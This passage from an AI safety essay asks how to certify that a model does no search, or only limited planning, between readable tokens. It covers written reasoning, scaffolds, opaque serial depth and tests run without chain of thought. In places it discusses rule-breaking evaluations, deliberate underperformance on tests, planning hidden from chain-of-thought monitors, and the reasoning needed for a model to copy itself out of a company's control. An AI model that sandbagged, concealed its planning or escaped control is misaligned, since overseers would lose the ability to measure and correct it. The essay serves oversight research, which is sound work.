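An experimenter could measure this with the corner-seeking program and its imitator by starting both along the usual route and closing it when they are halfway. Some closures would resemble obstacles from training, while others would require the agent to go back and choose a different route. An imitator that handles only the familiar closures has learned particular detours. If it also handles the others, the experimenter should look for search inside it.

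Developers already run a version of this test on language models. After its pre-release audits failed to warn of severe misalignment, Anthropic added a hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope, which can show whether a model will break the rules when it can't succeed by following them. A tester could run the exercise with and without written reasoning to find out whether the model relies on a learned response or works out a new plan. If the model leaves the permitted scope only when it can reason in text, the planning probably happens in that text and not within a single forward pass.

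## Search spread over reasoning text, tools and groups of agents

A language model can take part in a search even if none of its forward passes contains one, because the search can run across hundreds of passes. A scaffold, the ordinary software around a model, can extend the search across many calls and agents.

### A number puzzle solved in text

In the game Countdown, a player combines numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22. A model might write these lines:

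| Line | Text | Part of the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Possible first steps: 5 + 7 or 3 × 5. | Two candidates |
| 2 | 5 + 7 = 12, which leaves 3 and 12. | Predicted outcome of 5 + 7 |
| 3 | 3 and 12 make 15, 9, 36 or 4, but not 22. | Score of 5 + 7: failure |
| 4 | Go back to 3, 5 and 7. | Backing up |
| 5 | 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves 7 and 15. | Predicted outcome of 3 × 5 |
| 6 | 7 + 15 = 22. | Score of 3 × 5: success |
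| 7 | The answer is 3 × 5 + 7. | Choice |

The whole text meets the definition of search, but each pass does much less. A pass only has to add two numbers after "5 + 7 =", or detect that 22 is missing after the list in line 3. Heuristics like the ones that do arithmetic in Llama could handle both, so a no-search certificate could be true of every pass. The text is the memory, as the five markers were for Chapman's Blockhead.

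### What written steps add in theory

After a transformer writes a token, it can start again at the first layer with the result of the previous pass. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 32,000 layers in sequence.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what this is worth. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. They proved that

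$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. So a transformer that writes t tokens can do at least as much as a Turing machine that runs for t steps. To prove this, Merrill and Sabharwal used a slightly modified transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine and looks up earlier tokens to recover what the machine had stored.

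A model can determine whether a path leads from one point to another in any directed graph if its number of reasoning tokens grows with the square of the input's length. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the length, the model can't always do this, assuming a standard conjecture. With any polynomial number of tokens, it can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These include planning in Markov decision processes, which a shallow network probably can't do in a single pass.

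Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for circuits. With T written tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. The distance-spreading program on a 10 by 10 grid has a circuit of about 3 million gates, so roughly 3 million tokens would be enough. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as combining a long series of permutations, which is like following five cups while someone keeps swapping them. The networks needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but otherwise needed many layers or failed.

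But a single layer was enough to learn parity without any text, so a limit on transformers probably does not explain why Xu and colleagues' model failed to work out parity one digit ahead.

These proofs show that a transformer with the right weights can do the search, but not that training will find those weights. The small networks that Saparov and colleagues trained had trouble learning to search large graphs, even when they wrote the search out one step at a time. The proofs also assume that every step is correct. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, by Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, approximates a model's accuracy on a task of N steps as p^N, where p is the chance of getting one step right, and reports values of p above 0.92 for frontier models in two of three domains. At 0.92, a model would get 1.5% of 50-step problems right, and at 0.99 it would get 61%, so a long search in text needs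 some way to catch errors.

### Models trained on written searches

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to search in text. They had 12 simple search programs attempt 500,000 Countdown problems with four numbers each. The programs used breadth-first or depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before it tries another. The programs solved 57% of the problems, and the researchers kept the failed searches in the training data. In one successful example, the text goes through 31 operations to find the three that turn 74, 24, 36 and 44 into 18: 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

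A model with 250 million weights, trained from scratch on these texts, solved 51.27% of problems with new numbers, compared with 25.73% for the same kind of model trained on 500,000 correct solutions that left out the search. The searching model had to do its own arithmetic and made about two errors per text. It did not closely follow any one of the 12 programs.

The researchers then trained the searching model further on its own attempts, favoring correct ones. Afterward, it solved about 36% of a sample of problems that the programs had failed to solve when generating the training data, and about 4% of a harder sample that none of the 12 programs could solve. Unlike a network that copies only a search program's moves, this model was also trained on the lines the programs rejected, so it could learn the search procedure and improve on it slightly.

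In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained transformers on records of the route-finding algorithm A\* solving mazes and Sokoban levels. A record lists each position the algorithm evaluates, with the cost of reaching it and the estimated cost remaining. The model writes such a record and then the plan. In more than 90% of the test mazes, it reproduced both, thousands of tokens in all, without a mistake.

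For Sokoban, they also tried to make the search more efficient. The model wrote 32 records for each training level. If the shortest record that ended in an optimal plan was shorter than the original, it replaced the original in the training data. After three rounds of this, the researchers compared the model, which they call Searchformer, with others on 200 new levels:

| Model | Weights | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves |
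|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only the plan | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Writes a search like that of A*, then the plan | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Writes only the plan | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

When Searchformer found an optimal plan, its search was on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. But the largest model did about as well without writing out any search, so on these levels extra weights could replace most of the benefit of a written search. Nobody has checked whether that model searches within its forward passes.

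Such comparisons favor the models that search, because those models write far more text. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave the same amount of computation to models that backtrack in writing and models trained only on correct solutions. The models trained only on correct solutions made many independent attempts, which a program then checked. On Countdown, this worked better than written backtracking and usually took fewer than ten attempts on the problems the model could solve. The backtracking model had copied the inefficiencies of the depth-first search in its training data. On hard Sudoku puzzles, written backtracking worked better.

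### How much reasoning models search in text

Today's reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought largely through reinforcement learning, without a search program to copy. According to *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025), reasoning models often alternate between exploring and checking, while other models mostly carry out one approach from start to finish.

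*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) measured how often the model Qwen3-8B backtracks in its reasoning. The study used 6,000 of the model's chains of thought on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same model, with its written reasoning switched off, then scored each line for backtracking. With a cutoff in the middle of the scoring range, 77 to 84% of the chains that led to correct answers backtracked at least once, compared with about 98% of those that led to wrong answers. In chains that led to wrong answers, backtracking more often came in clusters and continued until late in the text.

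A reversal is not always search, since a model that corrects an arithmetic error isn't comparing alternatives. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the definition of search by reconstructing a tree of partial solutions from the reasoning text. A second language model labels each step, for instance as deriving a result or rejecting a hypothesis, and an ordinary program builds the tree from these labels.

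The shape of Qwen3-8B's tree depended on the task. In the 24 Game, which is Countdown with a target of 24, the model tried one combination after another from the same start, much as in the worked puzzle. On logic puzzles, it wrote one long chain of deductions that split into a few cases. It searched least on PlanBench, the task that most resembles planning, where it had to find a valid sequence of actions and its chain rarely branched.

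Its scoring was also unreliable, so it could search in text and still choose badly. In a typical failure in the 24 Game, the model found a correct answer but then settled on one that depended on an invalid step.

### Whether the text carries the computation

Several experiments suggest that the search a model writes down usually affects its answer, though it is possible for the text to have no effect. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied ten reasoning models and found that answers were wrong more often when a larger share of the steps were in abandoned branches. When they deleted failed branches from chains of thought that had led to wrong answers, accuracy rose substantially. The failed branches must therefore have affected the later passes, even after the model had abandoned them.

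In *Time-for-Accuracy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted the early steps of solutions to school mathematics problems. Models still gave nearly perfect answers when they could read the answer off the remaining text, but did much worse when they had to use that text to solve the problem again. Some written steps therefore contain work that the model can't easily redo, while others are redundant once the answer is in the text.

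However, the reasoning text may not contain the whole computation. Qin and colleagues trained a Countdown model on searches with one step left out, and it did better than the model that wrote out every step. The model trained on the shortened searches must have done the missing step within its forward passes. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately omitted estimates of how promising each state was from their texts, so a reader can see which candidates the model considered, but not why it tried one before another. Searchformer's records do include such estimates.

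An investigator could test whether a model relies on its written scores by changing them. In the worked puzzle, the investigator could change line 3 to "3 and 12 make 22". If the model relies on the text, it should stop there and give an answer that starts with 5 + 7. If it goes on to 3 × 5 anyway, it has either rechecked the arithmetic or scored the candidates outside the text.

### Programs that call the model many times

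A scaffold can take over the search. In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes next steps and rates the resulting states, while an ordinary breadth-first or depth-first program selects what to explore next. Suppose such a program works on a four-number Countdown problem, which takes three steps, and that it requests five continuations of each state and keeps the five best states after each step. It calls the model 11 times for proposals and 55 times for ratings. If each rating covers one state, the model never has to compare two states, because the program does that.

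The independent attempts in Qin and colleagues' experiments are a simpler form of search, a version of best-of-n sampling with a pass-or-fail test. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one success. An investigator who read only one attempt would find no search in it. The method needs a reliable test, which is easy to write for Countdown and Sudoku but not for most tasks. A program can also put the best attempts back into the prompt and ask the model to improve them, as the script in Veedrac's story might have done.

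A model can also write the search program. Breadth-first search takes perhaps 20 lines of code, and a language model has seen it so often that it can write it from memory. If the model can run code, an ordinary computer does the searching, and neither the forward passes nor the chain of thought has to compare anything. With four numbers, there are 24 possible first steps, 12 second steps and four third steps, or 1,152 sequences, and a program can try them all in a fraction of a second.

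### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a very large-scale system of this kind to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens, which implies roughly 130 billion forward passes.

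The candidates in this search were versions of the problem and ways to attack it. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. The agents, which could run code, worked out where these approaches led. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could check, and checking it.

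People did part of the scoring and choosing. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result. They also used the coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with other groups. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares this role to a bumblebee carrying pollen between flowers.

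People had also narrowed the search before it began. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The rumor was about unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Credit is in dispute, although OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work. The search left to the agents was still far larger than one forward pass could hold.

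### What a certificate for one pass leaves out

A no-search certificate for one forward pass would not cover OpenAI's system. To cover it, the certificate's scope C would have to include the chains of thought, the scaffold, any code the agents run and the messages between them. A certificate with that scope would be false for most agents that developers now deploy. A developer could make it true by removing written reasoning, code and repeated attempts, but this would make the system much less useful.

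A system that does no search itself can become part of one. Suppose a spam filter only gives one verdict per message, in a single pass. A spammer can write a thousand versions of a message, run the filter on each one and send a version that gets through. The filter then does the scoring in the spammer's search, although a certificate that the filter does no search would still be true. A certificate for a deployed system should therefore also state who can call the system and how often.

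### Search that people can read

A certificate that a single pass contains no search could still be useful as half of a larger safety argument, because any search would then have to go through text, code or messages, which people can read. If the deceptive agent that Hubinger and colleagues describe could compare its plans only in writing, an overseer might find the comparison.

Text and code are much easier to inspect than activations. A simple program could count every candidate and every return to an earlier state in the texts that Gandhi and colleagues used. A scaffold's source code shows exactly how it compares candidates, and its logs can record every program the model ran. By contrast, researchers needed about six years to trace how plans form in a Sokoban network like the one Guez and colleagues trained.

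Ordinary reasoning text is harder to interpret than a list of operations. In the *ARBOR* study, Li and colleagues asked human reviewers to check their method's findings. The reviewers confirmed 78% of the steps the method marked as unsupported, but only 32% of the cases in which it reported that the model had abandoned a promising line of reasoning. The text often doesn't show whether a line of reasoning could still have succeeded.

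Large systems also produce more text than people can read. One person would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, to read the 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes project at ten seconds each. Overseers would have to leave most of the reading to software, which makes mistakes.

The larger argument also fails if the model can make the important comparisons before it writes anything. The Countdown model that skipped a step did some of its work this way, and *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model that runs the same layers repeatedly switched answers in 32% of cases without writing any text. A chain of thought with no sign of search is therefore good evidence of no search only if the model can't do much planning in the passes between tokens.

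## Certifying a limit on planning ability instead of the absence of search

A certificate could directly address how much a model can plan between tokens by stating that, on a given kind of task and with given resources, the model cannot plan beyond a given level. For example, a developer might certify that a network can't choose the right first move in a maze within one forward pass when the choice depends on more than 30 later steps. This claim applies whether the network searches, follows heuristics or does something in between, so nobody has to decide where search begins. Support for it could come from the network's architecture, tests or a mathematical proof.

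### Counting the steps between readable tokens

A forward pass can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps that a system can compute without passing through something people can read, such as a token in its chain of thought.

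To count the steps, they treat the network as a circuit. Each gate does one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, or applying a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from an input to an output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network is that of the shallowest one:

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

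Here f is the function that the network computes with weights θ, C ranges over the circuits that compute f, and P ranges over the paths through C. The number of gates in C may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without this limit, C could be a lookup table, whose depth grows only linearly with input size, and a network that computes a much longer chain of steps would appear shallower than it is. The limit makes little difference for current transformers, because their inputs are so large that the table would usually be deeper than the network.

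Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. Neurons in the first hidden layer have only one input, so they need one step to multiply and one to replace negative numbers. Neurons in the second have four inputs, so they need one step to do all the multiplications at once, two to add the products in pairs and then add the two sums, and one to replace negative totals. The output only multiplies and adds, which takes three steps, so the whole network takes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

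Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds run from 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but a bound only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to the largest model's bound.

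The result depends on what counts as readable. In 2026, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed a more exact rule. Roughly, a token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human text, code or images. Developers must not have added new symbols without human meanings, or changed the model so that it treats tokens as another kind of data. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

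$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17\big)$$

L is the number of layers, D is the number of values the network keeps for each token, and T is the length of the text in tokens. The half-brackets mean rounding up. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 62 layers, 5,376 values per token and 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 5,332. That is less than half of the bound of 11,662, partly because Redwood allows more powerful gates. Depths can be compared only if they were calculated under the same rules.

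By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that. A developer can calculate a model's depth before training it, but can't test its ability that early. However, the count ignores how clear the text is, so tokens still count as readable even if training garbles the model's chain of thought.

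### Loops, latent thoughts and shared caches

Some architectures make the unreadable chain much longer. A looped transformer sends its intermediate results through the same layers again before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice. This roughly doubles the model's depth without adding weights.

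A model with continuous latent thoughts feeds its final internal state back in as the next input, instead of writing a token after each step of reasoning. It may do this many times before it writes anything, and each latent thought adds the depth of a full forward pass. A memory of stored activations that the model can read and rewrite removes the limit, because each use can build on the last.

A transformer caches intermediate results for earlier tokens so that later tokens can use them. In the ordinary design, a layer reads only what the same layer computed for those tokens, so results from the top layers can get back to the bottom only as text. A looped model breaks this rule if its passes share cache space. For example, if it makes ten passes per token but has cache space for only five, the sixth pass overwrites the first. The first pass on the next token then reads what the sixth pass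 computed for the previous token. Each new token therefore lengthens the chain of dependent computation by about five passes, whatever the tokens are.

The table shows the effect for a model whose layers have a depth of 10,000 when they run once.

| Design | Longest unreadable chain |
|---|---|
| One pass per token | 10,000 steps |
| Two passes per token | 20,000 steps |
| Ten passes per token, separate caches | 100,000 steps |
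| Ten passes per token, five shared spaces, 1,000 tokens | About 50 million steps |
| 1,000 latent thoughts | 10 million steps |
| Rewritable memory of activations | No fixed limit |

A developer who discloses only the number of loops per token has therefore not disclosed the depth.

### Why a shallow network can still plan well

Even an exact depth would be a poor guide to planning ability, because a network needs very little depth to use stored knowledge. Looking up one of the roughly 5 billion entries in the table for the 5 by 5 grid takes around 35 two-way choices in a row, or about 100 steps. Redwood's rules allow circuits with up to 10^26 gates, which is easily enough for this table. Larger networks also don't need to be deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a program to estimate the depth of a model with 91 billion weights, about 11 billion of which it uses for each token. The estimate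 was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights.

Parallel work also adds little depth. On a 10 by 10 grid, each round of the distance-spreading program takes about four steps: two to find the lowest of four neighbors, one to add 1 and one to keep the walls closed. All 99 rounds take about 400 steps, and the bound for even the smallest Gemma 3 model is more than ten times that. A real transformer can't use all its steps for search, since each layer uses many of them to add up long lists of numbers. But the depth bound alone doesn't exclude a complete search of this grid.

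Some tasks also need fewer steps in a row than they seem to. A network could follow a set of cups through 1,000 swaps in ten rounds instead of 1,000 steps by combining neighboring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that planning in Markov decision processes is probably hard to do in parallel, but nobody can use that result to turn a depth of 11,662 into a maximum number of moves.

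### Tests without written reasoning

Researchers directly test what a model can do between tokens by making it answer at once, without a chain of thought. They often report the result as a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems without a chain of thought.

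Such results depend on how researchers prompt the model. Adding filler tokens before the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 500, can help. In an ordinary transformer, filler gives the network more places to work in parallel without lengthening the chain of steps. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common tests, but warned against assuming the same of larger models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%.

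Models also seem to do useful computation at the filler positions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, researchers swapped the results that two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, had stored at those positions between problems, and the answers switched accordingly. A certifier who tested a model only without filler could therefore set the limit too low, even after calculating the model's depth perfectly.

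### What GPT-6 Astra can do before it writes

The estimates rose sharply with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics without chain of thought, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noted that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

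*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* used a wider set of 37 tests. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which made it hard to find the point where it starts to fail. On the 31 tests with short answers, the fitted curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour.

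One commenter objected that Astra might well solve some tasks that take two to four hours, and preferred to conclude only that its horizon is probably longer than 8 minutes. This objection is serious for a certificate, because certifying a limit on ability requires the upper end of the range, which here depends on failures that nobody has observed.

Astra's ability also varies enormously between tasks. The last column below gives a separate horizon for each test, using the median estimate.

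| Test, without chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Tower of London, a puzzle about moving balls between pegs | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| KenKen, a puzzle that combines arithmetic with a number grid | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

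Astra's horizon for mathematics is nearly 100 times its horizon for KenKen. A certifier who tested only number puzzles would badly underestimate Astra's ability in mathematics, so a single figure for "planning ability" would mean little. The tasks in this table that most resemble planning have the short horizons.

Rohan Subramani tested chains of facts, which leave less room for parallel work because each link depends on the one before. In one question, the model has to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river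 through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%.

Subramani concludes that Astra can handle about four or five links when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. These are rough figures from 24 prompts, but Subramani wrote many of the questions for this test, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Astra often gets questions wrong that a person who knew the facts could answer in less than two minutes, so its half-hour horizon in mathematics doesn't carry over to these questions.

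It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from architecture. Shortly before the release, the news outlet The Information reported that Astra uses looped layers, also called recurrent depth. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, though Raschka thinks it highly likely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of its 2023 model GPT-4. He didn't say whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer, which would matter if the model shared a cache between loops.

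Subramani suspects that loops help a lot even when they add little depth, because the model gets several chances to retrieve facts from the same layers. Raschka attributes most of the improvement to better training methods and data. Either way, if Pachocki's figure covers the whole unreadable chain, a model's planning horizon can grow several times over while its depth at most doubles, so a developer can't treat stable depth as evidence of stable ability. Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

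### What a failed test can support

A test can show that a model is able to solve a problem, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with that prompt on that occasion. OpenAI therefore describes its evaluations as a lower bound on ability, and notes that other prompts, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more. A model could also underperform deliberately.

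Adding 500 counting tokens as filler raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points, from 77.1%, but adding ten lowered its score on another test by 14.2 points. No single way of prompting therefore gets the best performance on every task.

A certifier can narrow the gap by trying hard to prove the limit wrong. The testers could compare hundreds of prompts, with and without filler, and then train a copy of the network on the task they are testing. If the copy still fails after 100,000 examples, a better prompt is unlikely to make the original succeed. The tasks should also get harder in small steps until the network does no better than guessing. A gradual decline to that level is much better evidence of a limit than a low average, which might come from a misunderstood instruction. Many of the benchmarks used for Astra had no tasks hard enough to bring performance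 down to that level.

### Proofs about small networks

Unlike a list of prompts, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. For a small enough task, a computer can try them all. A computer that ran a small network on 100,000 boards per second would get through every 5 by 5 grid in 14 hours. The result would be the network's exact accuracy on those grids, so no untested prompt could reveal more ability. The same method would take far too long for 10 by 10 grids.

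In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied proofs that avoid checking every input. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Such a transformer can solve the task by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it to the output. Someone who understands this mechanism can calculate the most that the other numbers could distort the output, which covers a whole group of inputs at once.

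The researchers created 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these worst cases add up until the bound is too loose to be useful.

Each of these networks has one layer, and those for four numbers have fewer than 10,000 weights. The largest Gemma 3 model has nearly 3 million times as many. The proofs also give a lower bound on a network's accuracy, whereas a limit on ability requires an upper bound. Similar methods could in principle show that a network must fail on a given share of inputs. For a language model, the proof would have to hold for every prompt up to a given length, because its purpose is to cover prompts that nobody has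 tried. No one is close to such a proof for a model that people use.

### A sample certificate

For now, a certificate for a large network would have to rely mostly on tests. The example certificate below is for an imaginary network N with 60 layers and 8,192 values per token, and all its results are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| System | N with its weights of December 1, 2026. It answers with one token, after a prompt of at most 8,192 tokens, which may include filler. Each layer runs once per token. N has no tools, chain of thought or memory between prompts. |
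| Tasks | Newly generated 20 by 20 mazes with two possible first moves. One leads to the goal and the other into a dead end. Simple cues, such as the direction of the goal, favor neither move. |
| Bound | When N has to follow both paths for more than 30 steps to tell them apart, it picks the right move at most 55% of the time. Guessing gives 50%. |
| Evidence from tests | Testers chose the best of 200 prompts and trained a copy of N on 100,000 other mazes. On 10,000 new mazes beyond the 30-step limit, N and the copy each picked the right move 51% of the time. Accuracy had declined steadily from 97% at five steps. |
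| Evidence from architecture | By Redwood's formula, N has a depth of 4,920 steps. |
| Expiry | The certificate ends after 12 months. It ends earlier if anyone changes the weights, the number of loops, the cache, the tools or the permitted output, or finds a prompt that beats the bound. |

With 10,000 mazes, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so most of the gap between 51% and 55% is an allowance for prompts the testers missed. Nobody can calculate how large this allowance should be. Before issuing the certificate, testers could estimate it by asking an independent team to try to exceed the bound.

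The depth of 4,920 does little to support the bound. Spreading distances over all 400 cells of a 20 by 20 maze would take about 1,600 steps, so N is deep enough to solve any maze of this size. The figure is more useful as a record of the architecture, since a deeper later version would need new tests.

Several ordinary changes would void the certificate:

- A delivery company fine-tunes N on its own routes. The trained copy's failure is some reassurance, but it shows the effect of only one training method on one set of mazes. The new weights need their own tests.
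- A developer lets N run code. N can then write a short breadth-first search and solve every maze. Its depth stays the same by Redwood's count, which treats outside computers as separate from the AI system.
- An engineer runs the 60 layers twice per token. The weights don't change, but the depth doubles to 9,840. Raschka describes experiments in which reusing layers improved performance on multi-step mathematics without adding weights. Some looped models even let the operator choose the number of loops, so one setting could void the certificate.
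- A user lets N write 1,000 tokens before it answers. It can then explore the maze in text, as the Countdown models did with their sums.

The company in the first example might not realize it had voided the certificate, so someone would have to check the expiry conditions whenever the system changed. An automatic comparison of weights, settings and tools could do most of the checking.

### How it compares with a certificate of no search

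Certifying a limit on planning ability avoids the hardest problems of certifying that a network does not search. The Sokoban network's plan-building and Leela's parallel evaluation of moves are difficult to classify as search or not, but researchers can measure how well both networks play. The limit also applies to every planning mechanism, so a network with millions of excellent heuristics would exceed it even if the network passed an inspection for search.

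Each certificate is a claim that something is absent, and its strength depends on how hard the investigators looked. For a no-search certificate, that strength depends on d, the probability that the method detects search when it is present. For a limit on ability, it depends on the probability that the testers would have brought out the ability if the network had it. The second probability is easier to estimate, because researchers can train a network to solve long mazes only after a secret phrase, then see whether testers who don't know the phrase uncover the ability. A similar trial for search would require networks that are known to search in many different ways.

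The one advantage of a no-search certificate is that knowing a system's mechanism can help predict its behavior on untested tasks. The sample certificate applies only to mazes, and Astra's results show that performance on one kind of task poorly predicts performance on another. Neither certificate rules out harmful behavior that requires no planning, such as repeating dangerous instructions from the training data. A developer could not honestly certify that a system that plans well has limited planning ability, but a correct no-search certificate could make that system look safer than it is.

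An overseer who relies on reading a model's chain of thought also needs a limit on planning ability, because a harmful plan made before the model writes anything is dangerous whether or not it comes from search. For this purpose, the tests should be closer to the plans that people fear than to mazes. Subramani guesses that a model needs at most about three linked steps of reasoning to deliberately fail a test in a simple way, and many more to copy itself out of a company's control. If the first guess is right, Astra can already do enough reasoning between tokens for the simplest of these plans. Nobody has measured how many steps the other plans require, so certifiers don't yet know how low the limit would have to be.
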